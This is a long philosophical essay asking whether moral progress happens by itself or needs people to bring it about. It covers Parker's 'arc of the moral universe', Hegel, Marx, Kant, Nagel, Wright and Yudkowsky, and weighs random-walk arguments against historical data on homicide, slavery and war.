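# Does moral progress happen by itself, or does it need people to bring it about?

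## What would it mean for moral progress to be guaranteed?

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, motives, practices or institutions. People who agree that some has happened (the usual example is the end of legal slavery) disagree about why. Some think the world tends to improve morally on its own, while others think it improves only when people work to improve it. The best-known statement of the first view is the saying "The arc of the moral universe is long, but it bends toward justice", which many people attribute to the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr.

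Martin Luther King's line that the arc of the moral universe bends toward justice comes from a passage published in 1853 by Theodore Parker, a Unitarian minister and abolitionist in Boston. Parker wrote that he did not "pretend to understand the moral universe". The arc "is a long one", he wrote, and his eye "reaches but little ways". He could not "calculate the curve" from experience, but he could "divine" it by conscience, and from what he could see he was "sure it bends towards justice". Young (2018), in *A Footnote to Truth*, found that the passage had been shortened to its familiar one-line form by 1918.

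Parker's listeners could not see the trend he described. In remarks reprinted in Bright Shiny Objects' *The Arc of Justice* (2026), Barack Obama recalled that federal law had made it a crime to harbour fugitive slaves, even in free states, and that armed officers had marched a young fugitive through Boston to a ship bound for the South. Parker conceded that "many a knave is rich, sleek, and honored". Yet he was thinking of slavery when he said, in the sermon quoted in Professor Buzzkill's *Martin Luther King*, that "things refuse to be mismanaged long" and that soon "all America will tremble".

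Parker gives his reasons for being sure earlier in the same sermon, *Of Justice and the Conscience* (1853), where he says justice has the place among persons and nations that gravity has among bits of matter. Matter cannot disobey its laws, but justice works "through conscious agents", who can resist it. Parker thought they could resist only for a time, because contrary wills "are sure to be overcome by the great general moral force". He would not rest his case on history, because people often disobey the moral law and their record therefore cannot reveal it, whereas observers can learn the laws of matter by watching matter obey them. He relied instead on conscience, which he took to perceive justice directly.

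Parker could learn from conscience, even an infallible one, what justice requires, but not that people will end up doing it. For that assurance he relied on God. Once he knows that a thing is true, he wrote in the preceding sermon, "I know it has the omnipotence of God on its side." A reader who does not share the theology can still accept the moral law, but has no assurance that people will come to follow it. The word "long" further weakens the claim as a prediction. Parker set no date, so no defeat, however bad, could count as evidence against it.

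King kept the theology and put more weight on the struggle. In his *Statement on Ending the Bus Boycott* of 20 December 1956, he told mass meetings in Montgomery, Alabama, that they had kept going in the faith that "as we struggle, God struggles with us", and that the arc, "although long, is bending toward justice". In his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, excerpted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Martin Luther King on when to act*, he called time neutral and wrote that "human progress never rolls in on wheels of inevitability". The two statements are compatible if King was confident of the outcome and denied only that waiting would bring it.

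Obama said in 2008 that the arc of the moral universe "doesn't bend on its own". In *Hope, Faith, and Metaphor in African American History*, an essay for the African American Intellectual History Society, the historian Nico Slate still finds a promise of relentless progress in the way Obama used the line. He thinks Parker, King and Obama all called people to act while suggesting that success was destined. Ta-Nehisi Coates, whom Slate also quotes, rejected that idea altogether, writing that the moral arc of his universe "bent toward chaos then concluded in a box".

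### What counts as progress

Part of the disagreement is about what is supposed to be improving. The philosopher Dale Jamieson starts from what he calls the naïve conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* reports as the view that moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. Jamieson (2002), in *Is There Progress in Morality?*, adds some refinements. We can tell that a society has improved by comparing it with its own past, without ranking every society against every other. Adding one slightly happy person to the world is not moral progress, even if the world then contains more happiness. A brief improvement probably doesn't count either if it is a necessary step towards something much worse. A guarantee of moral progress would therefore require more than a run of good decades.

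*Slavery, Carbon, and Moral Progress* (Jamieson, 2017) develops an index of moral progress. Jamieson lists cases that any plausible measure should recognise: an end to war and slavery, less poverty and class privilege, wider liberty, more power for marginalised groups, and respect for animals and nature. He points out that rival moral theories can endorse these cases, each for its own reasons. He also concedes that the list may reflect his own liberal culture, since a society organised around rank or the warrior's life counts as backward by its standards. Anyone who claims that moral progress is guaranteed faces the same problem and has to specify which list they are using.

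The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell instead distinguish nine types of moral progress, including better compliance with valid moral norms, better moral motivation, better moral reasoning, and a better understanding of which beings have moral standing. Another type is "proper demoralization", in which people stop condemning something that was never wrong.

A society can make one of these types of progress without making the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the treatment of animals as an example. People in Western societies are more likely than they were a few decades ago to accept that animals' interests matter, and many find factory farming hard to justify, yet most still eat its products, so their understanding has improved without a matching change in motivation. A society that reached the same view while eating more factory-farmed meat each year would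 be getting better in one respect and worse in another. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, suspect that better concepts and better reasoning are moral progress only so far as they lead to better conduct, motives or virtues. If they are right, a guarantee that people will come to hold the correct moral opinions would not be enough to guarantee moral progress.

### How strong a claim, and who does the work

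Even if people agree on what counts as moral progress, the claim that history "bends toward justice" could mean at least three things. The strongest is that progress is guaranteed, meaning that it must come, or is almost certain to come, whatever particular people choose. A weaker claim is that there is a tendency toward progress, a force that makes it more likely than regress but that people or events can block or reverse. The weakest is that progress is possible. Hegel, who saw history as the unfolding of freedom, thought progress was guaranteed. Kant, on the reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers, thought it was possible but not inevitable. Most philosophers now writing on the subject also claim only that it is possible.

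Over a long enough period, a tendency towards moral progress can look much like a guarantee. Suppose that each generation leaves its society's morals one step better with probability 0.6 and one step worse with probability 0.4, independently of what went before. The chance of standing above the starting point is about 63 per cent after ten generations and about 97 per cent after a hundred. But if a society that falls three steps below its starting point can never climb back, the chance that it will eventually fall that far is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30 per cent, and more time does not reduce it. These numbers are invented, and real moral change does not come in equal steps, but the example shows that favourable odds do not guarantee progress unless setbacks remain reversible.

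However strong the claim that moral progress is guaranteed, it does not settle what people contribute. At one extreme they contribute nothing, as when famine drives parents to sell their children into bondage and the sales stop only because the rains become more reliable. Buchanan and Powell would not count this as moral progress in any significant sense, because it comes about by luck, from causes beyond human control. In their view, progress in the strong sense requires that people's moral capacities improve or that people exercise them. This restriction is reasonable for deciding who deserves credit, but less helpful for asking whether the world improves by itself, because it rules out one answer by definition. A wider definition, which requires only that practices improve, leaves the question open.

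People may also bring about moral progress while pursuing other aims. Merchants who trade with foreigners want profit, but regular dealings can build trust between groups, which can make people more willing to treat outsiders decently. Parker allowed for this too, writing that great truths may ride on "so humble a beast as interest" and that nations have often welcomed them as good economics before accepting them as good morals.

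Deliberate agency is action people take to make things morally better. In the Montgomery bus boycott, for example, about 50,000 Black residents stayed off the city's buses for more than a year to protest against segregation, and organisers such as Jo Ann Robinson and E. D. Nixon did much of the work that kept the protest going. King admitted that the protesters had set out to get "modified segregation" but, after a Supreme Court ruling, "got total integration". People can act deliberately in this sense without foreseeing everything they achieve, as long as they are trying to make things better.

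Moral progress could be guaranteed and still need people to bring it about. A baker in a large city can be almost certain of selling bread tomorrow, whichever customers stay at home, although every loaf needs a buyer. Parker similarly claims that any given person may resist justice, but enough others will carry it forward. On such a view, individual effort still affects how soon justice comes and how many people suffer in the meantime. The baker can be confident because everyone gets hungry and customers mostly decide separately, so they are unlikely all to stay away at once. Anyone who says that people's efforts are bound to produce moral progress needs a comparable explanation of why enough people will always want justice and be free to act on it. Parker's explanation was Providence. Without it, a defender needs to find the explanation in some fact about human beings or their institutions.

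### Moral facts and the direction of history

Parker also believed that justice is real, a law of the universe that nobody invented. This belief is separate from his confidence, though it can look like the source of it. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Naturalist moral realists hold that moral facts are part of the natural world and can have causes and effects. If injustice consists, say, in one group dominating another, then it is as much a part of the world as poverty and can also make people angry or ill. Non-naturalist moral realists hold that moral facts are not natural facts and usually have no causal power, and that people know them by reason, somewhat as they know mathematics. Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no moral truths independent of attitudes or practices. It includes relativism,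 the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture's values. It also includes constructivism as Buchanan and Powell describe it, the view that the valid norms are those that an idealised process of reasoning would produce.

Parker's own comparison with mathematics shows why moral realism does not give moral change a direction. He said that no army could make one and one add up to more or less than two, but people still make mistakes in arithmetic, and they can ignore an unalterable truth for centuries. Naturalism gives moral facts some causal influence, but other causes can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the realist's claim that morality sets fixed goals for right action with the older claim that a law of history carries humanity towards its goal. Denying moral facts does not rule a direction in or out either, because attitudes and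 practices could drift steadily one way whether or not anything independent of them makes that way right. Realists and anti-realists can therefore each accept or reject the idea that moral change has a direction, and each of these four positions has defenders or something close to them.

Michael Huemer believes that there are moral facts and that we have moved towards them. He points to steep declines over recent decades and centuries in torture, murder, war, slavery, capital punishment and colonialism, and argues that the best explanation for such a coherent shift towards liberal values is that those values are true. Because he infers the moral facts from the shift, his argument is only as strong as the case that nothing else explains the shift equally well. It also covers only what has happened so far, so it doesn't show that moral progress is guaranteed.

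Thomas Nagel believes there are moral facts but does not assume that history will lead people to them. He thinks reasons against slavery existed for a very long time while people failed to recognise them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the world moves towards moral truths because they are true. He treats freedom of religion differently, because the reasons for it depend on later ideas about the individual and the state that people under feudalism could not have grasped. Peter Singer, also a moral realist, says that moral progress has come in spite of the blind forces of evolution. He credits reasoning, which can take people beyond their own desires and loyalty to their own group.

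Philip Kitcher comes closest to combining anti-realism with a direction for moral change. He recognises no fixed moral standard for people to discover, so he treats progress as movement away from problems. The original problem was what he calls altruism failure, in which members of a group ignore one another's interests. Between about 1.8 million and 10,000 years ago, when small human bands competed for scarce resources, such failures could be ruinous, and groups did better if their members could follow rules requiring them to heed one another's wishes. This created pressure towards one kind of moral improvement without any need for independent moral facts. The pressure amounts to at most a tendency, since Kitcher wants to make progress "more systematic, more frequent, and more secure", which would be unnecessary if progress were already certain.

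Jesse Prinz, a relativist, argues that what people call moral progress, even within one culture, is only "moral conversion" from one set of values to another. It looks like improvement, he says, because people judge the change by the values they now hold. He allows that the abolition of slavery may have been an improvement by "extramoral" standards, such as well-being or social stability. Someone who agreed with him could still ask whether history is bound to make people better off, but even if it were, they would not call that moral progress.

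## Have philosophers shown that history or the universe has a moral direction?

Parker's confidence rested on God's omnipotence, but an all-powerful God who wants justice might still leave it for the next life. The argument also needs the premise that God intends to bring justice about within history. Augustine of Hippo, a bishop who died in 430, believed in providence but not in that premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he held that God has chosen some people and destined them for progress, and has destined the rest of humanity for damnation.

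Later philosophers looked for a direction in history or nature without relying on revelation. Many of their arguments use teleology, which means explaining a process by the goal it is directed towards.

### Hegel and Marx

In *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, lectures first given in Berlin in 1822, Hegel starts from the premise that reason governs the world. He means that reason produces events and is not just an ideal in people's heads. His second premise is that Spirit, his name for reason as it works through human minds and institutions, is free by nature but becomes fully free only by coming to know that it is. He concludes that history must be the growth of people's consciousness of freedom. He says that people in the ancient East knew only that one man, the despot, was free, that the Greeks and Romans, who kept slaves, knew that some people were free, and that the Germanic peoples, under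 Christianity, were the first to learn that everyone is.

In Hegel's account, hardly anyone is trying to advance freedom. Caesar fought to protect his own position and safety, and by beating his rivals he became sole ruler of Rome, which Hegel considers a necessary step in world history. Hegel uses the phrase "cunning of reason" for the way people's passions move history forward while the people themselves suffer. He compares this to building a house. Builders use wind to fan the fire that works their iron, and the finished house keeps the wind out. In the same way, selfish people build up a legal order that then restrains them. Hegel acknowledges the suffering and calls history a "slaughter-bench", though he refuses to treat people's morality and religion as mere means.

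Hegel's argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, that reason governs the world. He told his audience that philosophy had already proved this, and that for historians it was a hypothesis which the record would confirm. But the record can hardly count against it if any disaster may turn out to be a means to freedom. In one of Hegel's own examples, a man sets fire to an enemy's house in revenge, and the fire spreads, ruins the neighbours and perhaps kills some of them. He uses this to show that actions have results nobody intended, which is true, but these results are worse than the intended one. If unintended results can be good or bad, something has to explain why together they should lead to freedom, and Hegel's explanation is the premise itself.

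Marx kept the idea of necessary stages and dropped Spirit. *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) starts from a society's productive forces, roughly its tools, skills and resources. At each stage in the development of these forces, people enter into property relations that suit that stage. As the forces grow, they come into conflict with those relations, which turn into "fetters", and an era of social revolution begins. Law, politics and ideas change in turn. For example, guild rules that limit how many workers a master may employ do little harm in a town of small workshops, but once machines make factories possible, factory owners have the motive and the money to get rid of the rules. Marx concludes that capitalism will end in the same way. Since he thinks it is the last form of production built on class conflict, its end would be a moral gain as well as an economic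 one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes history, in Marx's theory, as having a goal that operates outside the ordinary chain of causes. But Marx's 1859 preface mostly describes ordinary causes, which makes his argument easier to test than Hegel's. The argument has two gaps. First, Marx writes that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. This rules out a successful revolution before that point, but does not show that one will ever succeed. Second, a more productive society is not necessarily more just. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, made slavery in the American South more profitable. Marx also says that capitalism creates the material conditions for ending class conflict, but people could have those conditions and fail to use them.

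### Kant's unsocial sociability

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant had already described how selfish people might build just institutions, in more detail than either of them.

1. Every natural capacity of a creature will at some point develop fully, because nature does nothing in vain.
2. The distinctive human capacity is reason. One lifetime is too short to develop it, so it develops over many generations, each of which teaches the next.
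3. What drives the development is "unsocial sociability". People want company, but each also wants everything his own way and expects the others to resist. They compete for rank among neighbours they can neither stand nor leave, and the competition gets them over their laziness and brings out their talents.
4. Unchecked, this rivalry makes life together unbearable, so people submit to a common law. Under law the rivalry becomes useful. Trees in a forest grow straight because each has to reach past the others for light.
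5. States treat one another as lawless individuals once did. War, the cost of arms and finally exhaustion drive them into a league that protects even the smallest.
6. Inside each state, rulers find that restricting their subjects damages commerce and so weakens the state against its rivals. They gradually lift the restrictions.
7. History therefore moves towards just constitutions and peace between states, the conditions in which people can develop all their capacities, including their moral ones.

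Nobody in steps 3 to 6 has to aim at justice. Kant claimed in his *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even "a race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent. They would need a constitution that made their selfish aims check one another, so that in public they behaved as if they had no such aims. He added that the spirit of commerce, which cannot coexist with war, sooner or later takes hold in every state.

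The devils would not have become morally better, though. Kant thought the Europeans of his own day were civilised but still a long way from being moral. Kleingeld (1999), in *Kant, History, and the Idea of Moral Development*, explains how Kant expected this to change. A peace that states make out of self-interest is fragile, but while it lasts it allows better education. People educated this way can come to support peace for moral reasons, which makes it durable. Teachers can help, but they cannot make a pupil choose to be good. According to *Kant’s concept of history and the problem of progress*, this leaves a weakness in Kant's account, because political gains last only if people improve morally, and nature's plan cannot guarantee that they will. Kant's mechanism could give a society good laws, but further progress would depend on what people freely chose.

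The mechanism might not even get that far. Kleingeld calls Kant's picture of living things outdated because Kant wrote before Darwin. Natural selection does not ensure that every capacity develops fully. It has left some cave fish, for example, with eyes that do not work. Step 5 also assumes that states will survive their wars long enough to learn from them. Kant himself asked whether human discord might end in "a hell of evils" that destroyed civilisation. He replied that it would be unreasonable to find purpose in every part of nature but deny it to the whole. That reply no longer works, because biologists since Darwin have explained the parts without purpose.

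### Is nature's plan a fact or an assumption?

Scholars disagree about whether Kant claimed that nature really has such a plan. The 1784 essay supports both readings. Kant says that we can "confidently infer" the great change he describes, but a page or so later he says only that the idea of a plan "could still be of use". Critics of the Enlightenment such as Amy Allen and Reinhart Koselleck think he believed in a real direction. Kleingeld and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe the plan as a regulative principle, an assumption that guides people's thinking without counting as knowledge.

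Those who accept the second reading disagree about what the assumption is for. According to *Kant's Fourth Proposition* (2009), it is for making sense of the past. Historians need some idea of the whole to arrange their facts, and anyone who thinks the essay's main motive is moral has completely misunderstood it. Kleingeld agrees that Kant devised the plan for historians but finds a moral reason for it as well. Without hope of progress, people would have the same duties but would have to put their hopes in another world. Ertl's *The Guarantee of Perpetual Peace* (2020) also rests belief in the guarantee on moral grounds. Kant's wording in 1795 suits this view. He says the guarantee is not certain enough for predicting the future but is adequate for practical purposes, because it makes working for peace a duty.

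The moral reason supports a weaker conclusion than Kant sometimes wanted. Kleingeld argues that if people ought to work for a better world, then a better world must be possible, but it does not follow that one is coming. She quotes the Kant scholar Henry Allison: "Ought implies can, not shall." A doctor with a duty to try to save a patient must think recovery is possible, but need not think it is likely. On the regulative reading, then, Kant gives people a reason not to despair, but no evidence about where history is going. On the factual reading, his claim about where history is going depends on his outdated biology.

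### Nagel's natural teleology

Thomas Nagel tried to restore some purpose to nature without appealing to God. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) he argued that physics and natural selection, as now understood, cannot fully explain consciousness, reasoning or the knowledge of value. His argument about value starts from moral realism. He thinks pain is really bad, and that people can recognise this and act for that reason. Natural selection would have favoured whatever moral judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were true. If it fully explained those judgements, it would be a coincidence that any of them were correct. Nagel concludes that something more must explain why creatures who can recognise value exist.

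Nagel suggested that there may be teleological laws of nature. If the ordinary laws of physics leave several next steps open, a teleological law would make some of them more probable because they lead toward a certain kind of result, such as life, consciousness or beings who respond to value. No designer would have to intend the result. Nagel offered this as a possibility worth exploring, not as a worked-out theory.

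Nagel agreed with an earlier argument by the philosopher Sharon Street that evolutionary explanations of moral judgement conflict with moral realism. Street rejected realism, but Nagel concluded that the evolutionary explanation is incomplete, because he was more confident that pain really is bad than that the explanation is complete. Someone who starts with more confidence in biology has no reason to accept his conclusion. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, objected that an event can matter enormously to us without ever having been likely, so we don't need laws that favour minds to explain why minds exist. H. Allen Orr, an evolutionary biologist, pointed out that fungi, bacteria and flowering plants have flourished in huge numbers without being sentient, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nature is directed towards producing sentience.

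Even if Nagel is right, his laws would explain why there are beings who can respond to value, but not why they would get better at responding to it over time. The ancient Athenians could reason about right and wrong, yet they kept slaves. This fits Nagel's own view that people missed the reasons against slavery for a very long time.

### Wright on interdependence

The American journalist Robert Wright argues in *Nonzero* (1999) that evolution makes organisms and societies more complex, and that complexity favours cooperation, according to Scialabba (2026), a critic who reviewed Wright's latest book. This requires no new laws of nature. The argument is that people in more complex societies depend on more people, often far away, so more of their dealings are non-zero-sum, meaning that both sides can gain or both can lose, instead of one side gaining what the other loses. Those who cooperate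 then do better than those who don't, a point that game-theoretic models make precise. Cooperation therefore tends to spread, and people acquire a reason to care whether distant strangers live and prosper.

This tendency is plausible, but cooperation can be unjust. European and African slave traders, for example, cooperated with one another, and both profited. The incentive also applies only where people depend on one another. It gives them no reason to consider those who have nothing to offer them and cannot hurt them, which includes most animals.

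Wright's *The God Test* (June 2026) applies the same thinking to AI. In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he describes a long growth in organisation, from cells to many-celled animals to societies and now to something like a global brain. He expects AI to create dangers that no country can keep out by itself, such as an engineered pandemic or a hacking program that copies itself across borders. Governments therefore share an interest in controlling AI, which, by the reasoning of *Nonzero*, should push them to cooperate.

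Wright calls the situation a test because cooperation may not happen. If the United States and China both believe that whoever first builds a superintelligence will dominate the world, the one slightly behind has a strong incentive to attack before it is too late. Natural selection has also left people inclined to think their own side is right. Wright wants people to practise seeing things from other countries' points of view, and recommends meditation as one way to learn this. He hopes that cooperation will come about "to some extent naturally" but does not rely on it. In *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he compares the situation to the Bible's conditional offers of salvation, in which people have to become better or suffer for it.

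That makes the outcome depend on what people choose to do. Wright also worries that a government of the whole planet could turn totalitarian, with no rival left to compete with it. Such a world would be more complex than ours but much worse, so growing complexity cannot be a moral direction in itself. Scialabba doubts that a shared interest will even produce cooperation. He says the case for nuclear disarmament was just as obvious sixty years ago, and humanity did not act on it.

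### What would a world of fixed rules prevent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, devised a test for optimism of this kind in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The test uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. A cell with three living neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell is dead. These rules can carry out any computation, so a big enough grid could in principle contain thinking beings. Yudkowsky asks what would happen to them given only a starting pattern and the rules. A tyrant in that world could torture and kill a million people and live happily to old age, because the rules involve only cells and their neighbours and nothing in them would stop him.

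Yudkowsky thinks our world runs on physical laws that contain nothing about good and evil. When someone says that a terrible thing could never happen, he asks what prohibits it. He applies the question to atheists as well as believers, because people can trust in democracy, technology or positive-sum games much as others trust in God. He says Marx believed in a divine plan without believing in God. Another of his examples of misplaced faith is the idea that history's positive-sum trend can never reverse.

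Only defenders of the argument from providence can answer him directly, by saying that God prohibits it. Hegel would deny that physical laws are all that governs the world, but that denial depends on his first premise. Nagel would add laws that make beings who respond to value more likely to appear, but those laws would not stop such beings from destroying one another. Marx and Wright describe causes that could operate in a world of fixed rules, as does Kant in the middle steps of his argument, but in each case the causes leave other outcomes possible. A war could kill everyone before exhaustion leads them to make peace, a ruling class could put down every revolution, or one government could take over the world and keep it.

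Yudkowsky's question does less damage to weaker claims. Something can be almost certain even if no rule requires it. No law of motion forbids all the air in a room from collecting in one corner, but it never happens because almost every possible arrangement of the molecules spreads them out. Moral progress could be almost certain in the same way if almost every course that history might take led to it. Nobody has shown that, and the courses just described do not look as improbable as air collecting in a corner. A mere tendency towards moral progress is even easier to reconcile with fixed rules. Yudkowsky leaves room for claims about probability, but he says people are not ready to argue about them until they can picture a lawful universe in which dreadful things happen. He also thinks that people might one day build protections into the world that nature left out.

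Past atrocities refute some claims about history. Yudkowsky remembers believing as a child that there was a degree of horror at which God would step in. Anyone who still believes in such a limit has to set it above the Atlantic slave trade and the Holocaust. Those events also refute the ideas that each generation behaves better than the last and that justice arrives in time for the people who need it.

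Atrocities are compatible with the claim that justice will win in the end. Hegel and Kant both expected catastrophes and thought they would help bring about the good outcome. Atrocities are also compatible with the claim that history only tends toward justice, since a tendency allows for some terrible generations. But this compatibility doesn't support either claim, because we would also expect atrocities in a world with no moral direction. Humanity's record of recovering from disasters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if people had failed to survive one, nobody would be left to study the record.

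## Does the historical record show a direction, or only change?

Values that had drifted at random would still seem to have been improving all along to people who measured progress only by how closely earlier societies agreed with them. Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008) makes this point through Subhan, a character in one of his dialogues. Finding more to object to the further back one looks therefore proves little, though it leads many people to believe that their society's morals have improved steadily.

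### How random drift can look like progress

A random walk is a series of random steps with no favoured direction. Suppose a number represents a society's view on some moral question, and a coin toss moves it up or down by one at each step. If the number is D away from where it started, the next step makes the distance D + 1 or D − 1 with equal probability. The average of (D + 1)² and (D − 1)² is D² + 1, so each step adds one to the average squared distance. After n steps the average squared distance is n, so the typical distance is √n.

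The same calculation works backwards from today. A hundred steps ago, the society's view was typically 10 units from its present one, 25 steps ago 5 units, and four steps ago 2. People who take today's view as correct will therefore see their ancestors' errors shrink to nothing, although no step was more likely to go towards today's view than away from it. Over the next 25 steps, the society's view will typically move 5 units from today's, and people living then will see the same steady approach to their own view.

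The illusion gets stronger when people compare many values at once. With a single value, there is about a 73 per cent chance that the society was further from today's view 100 steps ago than 25 steps ago. With 26 values that drift independently, the chance that it was further away overall is over 99.9 per cent.

One reply is that people don't think of themselves as morally perfect. Yudkowsky can easily imagine a future civilisation that regards chimpanzees as people and condemns us for how we treated them. But he accepts that this doesn't answer the challenge, since people whose values were drifting at random could imagine the same thing. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, counts as moral progress only changes that a person considers better for a good reason, such as improved knowledge or reasoning. He has no argument for someone who sees only random change in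 the growing acceptance of homosexuality, and calls this a deep disagreement.

### What would distinguish a moral arc from a random walk?

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) outlined a test of whether moral change has a direction, but did not carry it out. He imagines 26 parameters, A to Z, on which a culture's values can vary from −1 to +1. One society might value racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. Suppose the morally correct value for some parameter is +0.8. If history bends towards justice, cultures near +0.8 should stay there or soon return (a "magnetic value"), and cultures that start at −0.6 should move towards it, with some setbacks (a "directional trend"). If values change at random, no value should be hard to leave, and across many cultures a parameter should fall about as often as it rises. Running the test would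 require a survey of moral values in many cultures across centuries or millennia.

A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested that moral change may have momentum, so that a society already moving one way tends to keep going. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of repeating the direction of the step before, the typical distance after 100 steps is about 29 units, compared with 10 if the steps were independent. The path will contain long runs that look purposeful, even though the first step's direction was random. Schwitzgebel would therefore rather compare cultures than follow one over time, because a moral arc should carry most cultures the same way, while momentum alone would carry some up and others down.

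A reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed the simpler test of counting how often moral judgements have flipped, reasoning that a random walk should produce more flips than a trend. But random walks also produce few flips. A coin-toss walk that starts at zero changes sign only three or four times in 100 steps on average, and a walk with momentum does so even less often. A judgement that has flipped once and stayed flipped is therefore weak evidence of a direction.

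A trend can also be real without being moral progress. The philosopher François Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that history might tend towards capitalist dominance. If societies that prized private property and hard work kept buying up or conquering the others, history would move towards those values, but that would not make them right. Anyone who calls such a trend moral progress needs a separate reason to think its result is good.

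Statistics on killing or slavery avoid part of Yudkowsky's problem, because the number of people murdered in a year does not depend on anyone's values. But the choice of what to count does depend on values, and someone who counted animals in factory farms would find a trend in the wrong direction. A single statistic can also change a lot by chance. If a bad practice starts out universal, any change will be an improvement. The evidence for a direction is better when separate societies change in the same way, change more than chance would explain, and do not change back.

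### Homicide

Historians can estimate homicide rates in parts of Europe back to the thirteenth century. In 1278 royal judges in London recorded 145 homicides for the 25 years since their last visit. The city had perhaps 40,000 people, so the rate was about 15 per 100,000 a year. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, collected about 390 such estimates from more than ninety publications and combined them with modern national statistics. He found that homicide rates in Europe fell by a factor of between 10 and 50 from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. In Amsterdam the rate fell from about 50 per 100,000 in the fifteenth century to about 1 in the nineteenth.

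The early figures are rough. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term*, which covers 1250 to 2023, comes with warnings about incomplete records and about changes in weapons and in the treatment of wounds. These problems probably don't account for a tenfold fall. If London had 80,000 people in 1278 instead of 40,000, its rate would still have been about 7. Missing records would make the medieval rates too low, so the real fall would be larger. Modern medicine saves many stabbing victims who would once have died, but Eisner places the main decline between the mid-sixteenth and early twentieth centuries, mostly before surgeons could do much for them.

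Eisner's early data come mainly from five areas: England, the Low Countries, Scandinavia, Germany with Switzerland, and Italy. If the murder rate in each area had been a separate random walk, the chance that all five would end lower than they began would be 1 in 32. But the decline seems to have begun in north-western Europe and spread outwards, so neighbours probably influenced one another, and the five declines are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. Even so, such a large fall over such a wide area is hard to put down to chance. Some of the fall may reflect a change in values as well as better policing, because killings by the elite fell especially fast and men fought one another less in public.

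But this is the history of one continent, and even there the decline was interrupted. Homicide rates in most European countries reached their lowest known levels around 1950 and then rose for decades. Worldwide, according to United Nations figures quoted by HumanProgress, the rate stayed at around 6 per 100,000 in the decade before 2015 and then fell from 5.9 to 5.1 by 2024. Nine years is too short to rule out chance. The world's regions have not converged on one level either. According to the United Nations' information service in Vienna (UNIS Vienna, 2023), the rates in 2021 were 2.2 in Europe, 12.7 in Africa and 15 in the Americas, where the rate was about the same as London's in 1278.

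### Slavery

The legal abolition of slavery is the clearest trend. In *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2013) writes that slavery was once legal everywhere, and that a wave of abolitions began in the eighteenth century and ended with Mauritania in 1980. Huemer treats such trends as evidence of moral truth. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he charts the dates of abolition for 49 countries and says that slavery is now illegal in every country.

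Slavery was at first legal everywhere, so the first changes could only have been towards abolition. But random change would have been very unlikely to end in abolition everywhere. Suppose that in every generation each country were as likely to legalise slavery as to abolish it. After a long time about half the countries would allow it, and the chance that none of Huemer's 49 did would be 1 in 2⁴⁹, or about one in 560 trillion. That figure is far too small because it treats the countries as independent, when in fact they copied one another and colonial powers imposed abolition on their colonies. But even if the 49 were equivalent to only ten independent countries, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

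Abolition has also lasted. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Other governments have used forced labour on a huge scale since then, but none has permanently brought back the legal ownership of people. In Schwitzgebel's terms, abolition looks like a magnetic value.

The main reason for caution is that the record of abolition is short. Someone studying the world in 1700 would have found that slavery had been legal in most large societies for thousands of years, and might have concluded that societies tend toward legal slavery. Two centuries of movement the other way show that this conclusion would have been wrong, and that a norm can last for a very long time and then collapse.

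The law on slavery and the number of people enslaved can follow different trends. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, produced by the International Labour Organization and the anti-slavery group Walk Free, puts the number of people in modern slavery on any given day in 2021 at 49.6 million, or about 6 in every 1,000 people alive. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. The estimates draw on surveys in 68 countries for forced labour and 75 for forced marriage. We cannot use them to judge whether slavery has become rarer since 1800, because nobody ran such surveys then and older counts of slaves generally left out forced wives. Legal systems in which courts and police help one person to own another have almost disappeared. That is an improvement in institutions, even though millions of people are still exploited illegally.

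### War

Pinker also argues that war has declined. By his figures, the annual death rate from wars between and within states fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War to almost 30 during the Korean War, the low teens during the Vietnam War, single digits in the 1970s and 1980s, and less than 1 in the early twenty-first century. Western European countries started about two new wars a year for six hundred years, but have started none with one another since 1945. Pinker admits that "only time will tell" whether the decline will last.

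Similar claims have been wrong before. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes one that the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle made in the 1850s, about sixty years before the First World War. He thought wars were clearly becoming less frequent, because his country had recently gone nearly forty years without one.

Long lulls in war are weak evidence of a trend because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war between states since 1823 has killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed more than 16 million. A death rate averaged over several decades therefore depends mostly on whether those decades include a giant war.

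Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least 5 million came 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52 per cent, so the long gap since the last one is unsurprising. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data neither support nor refute a lasting change.

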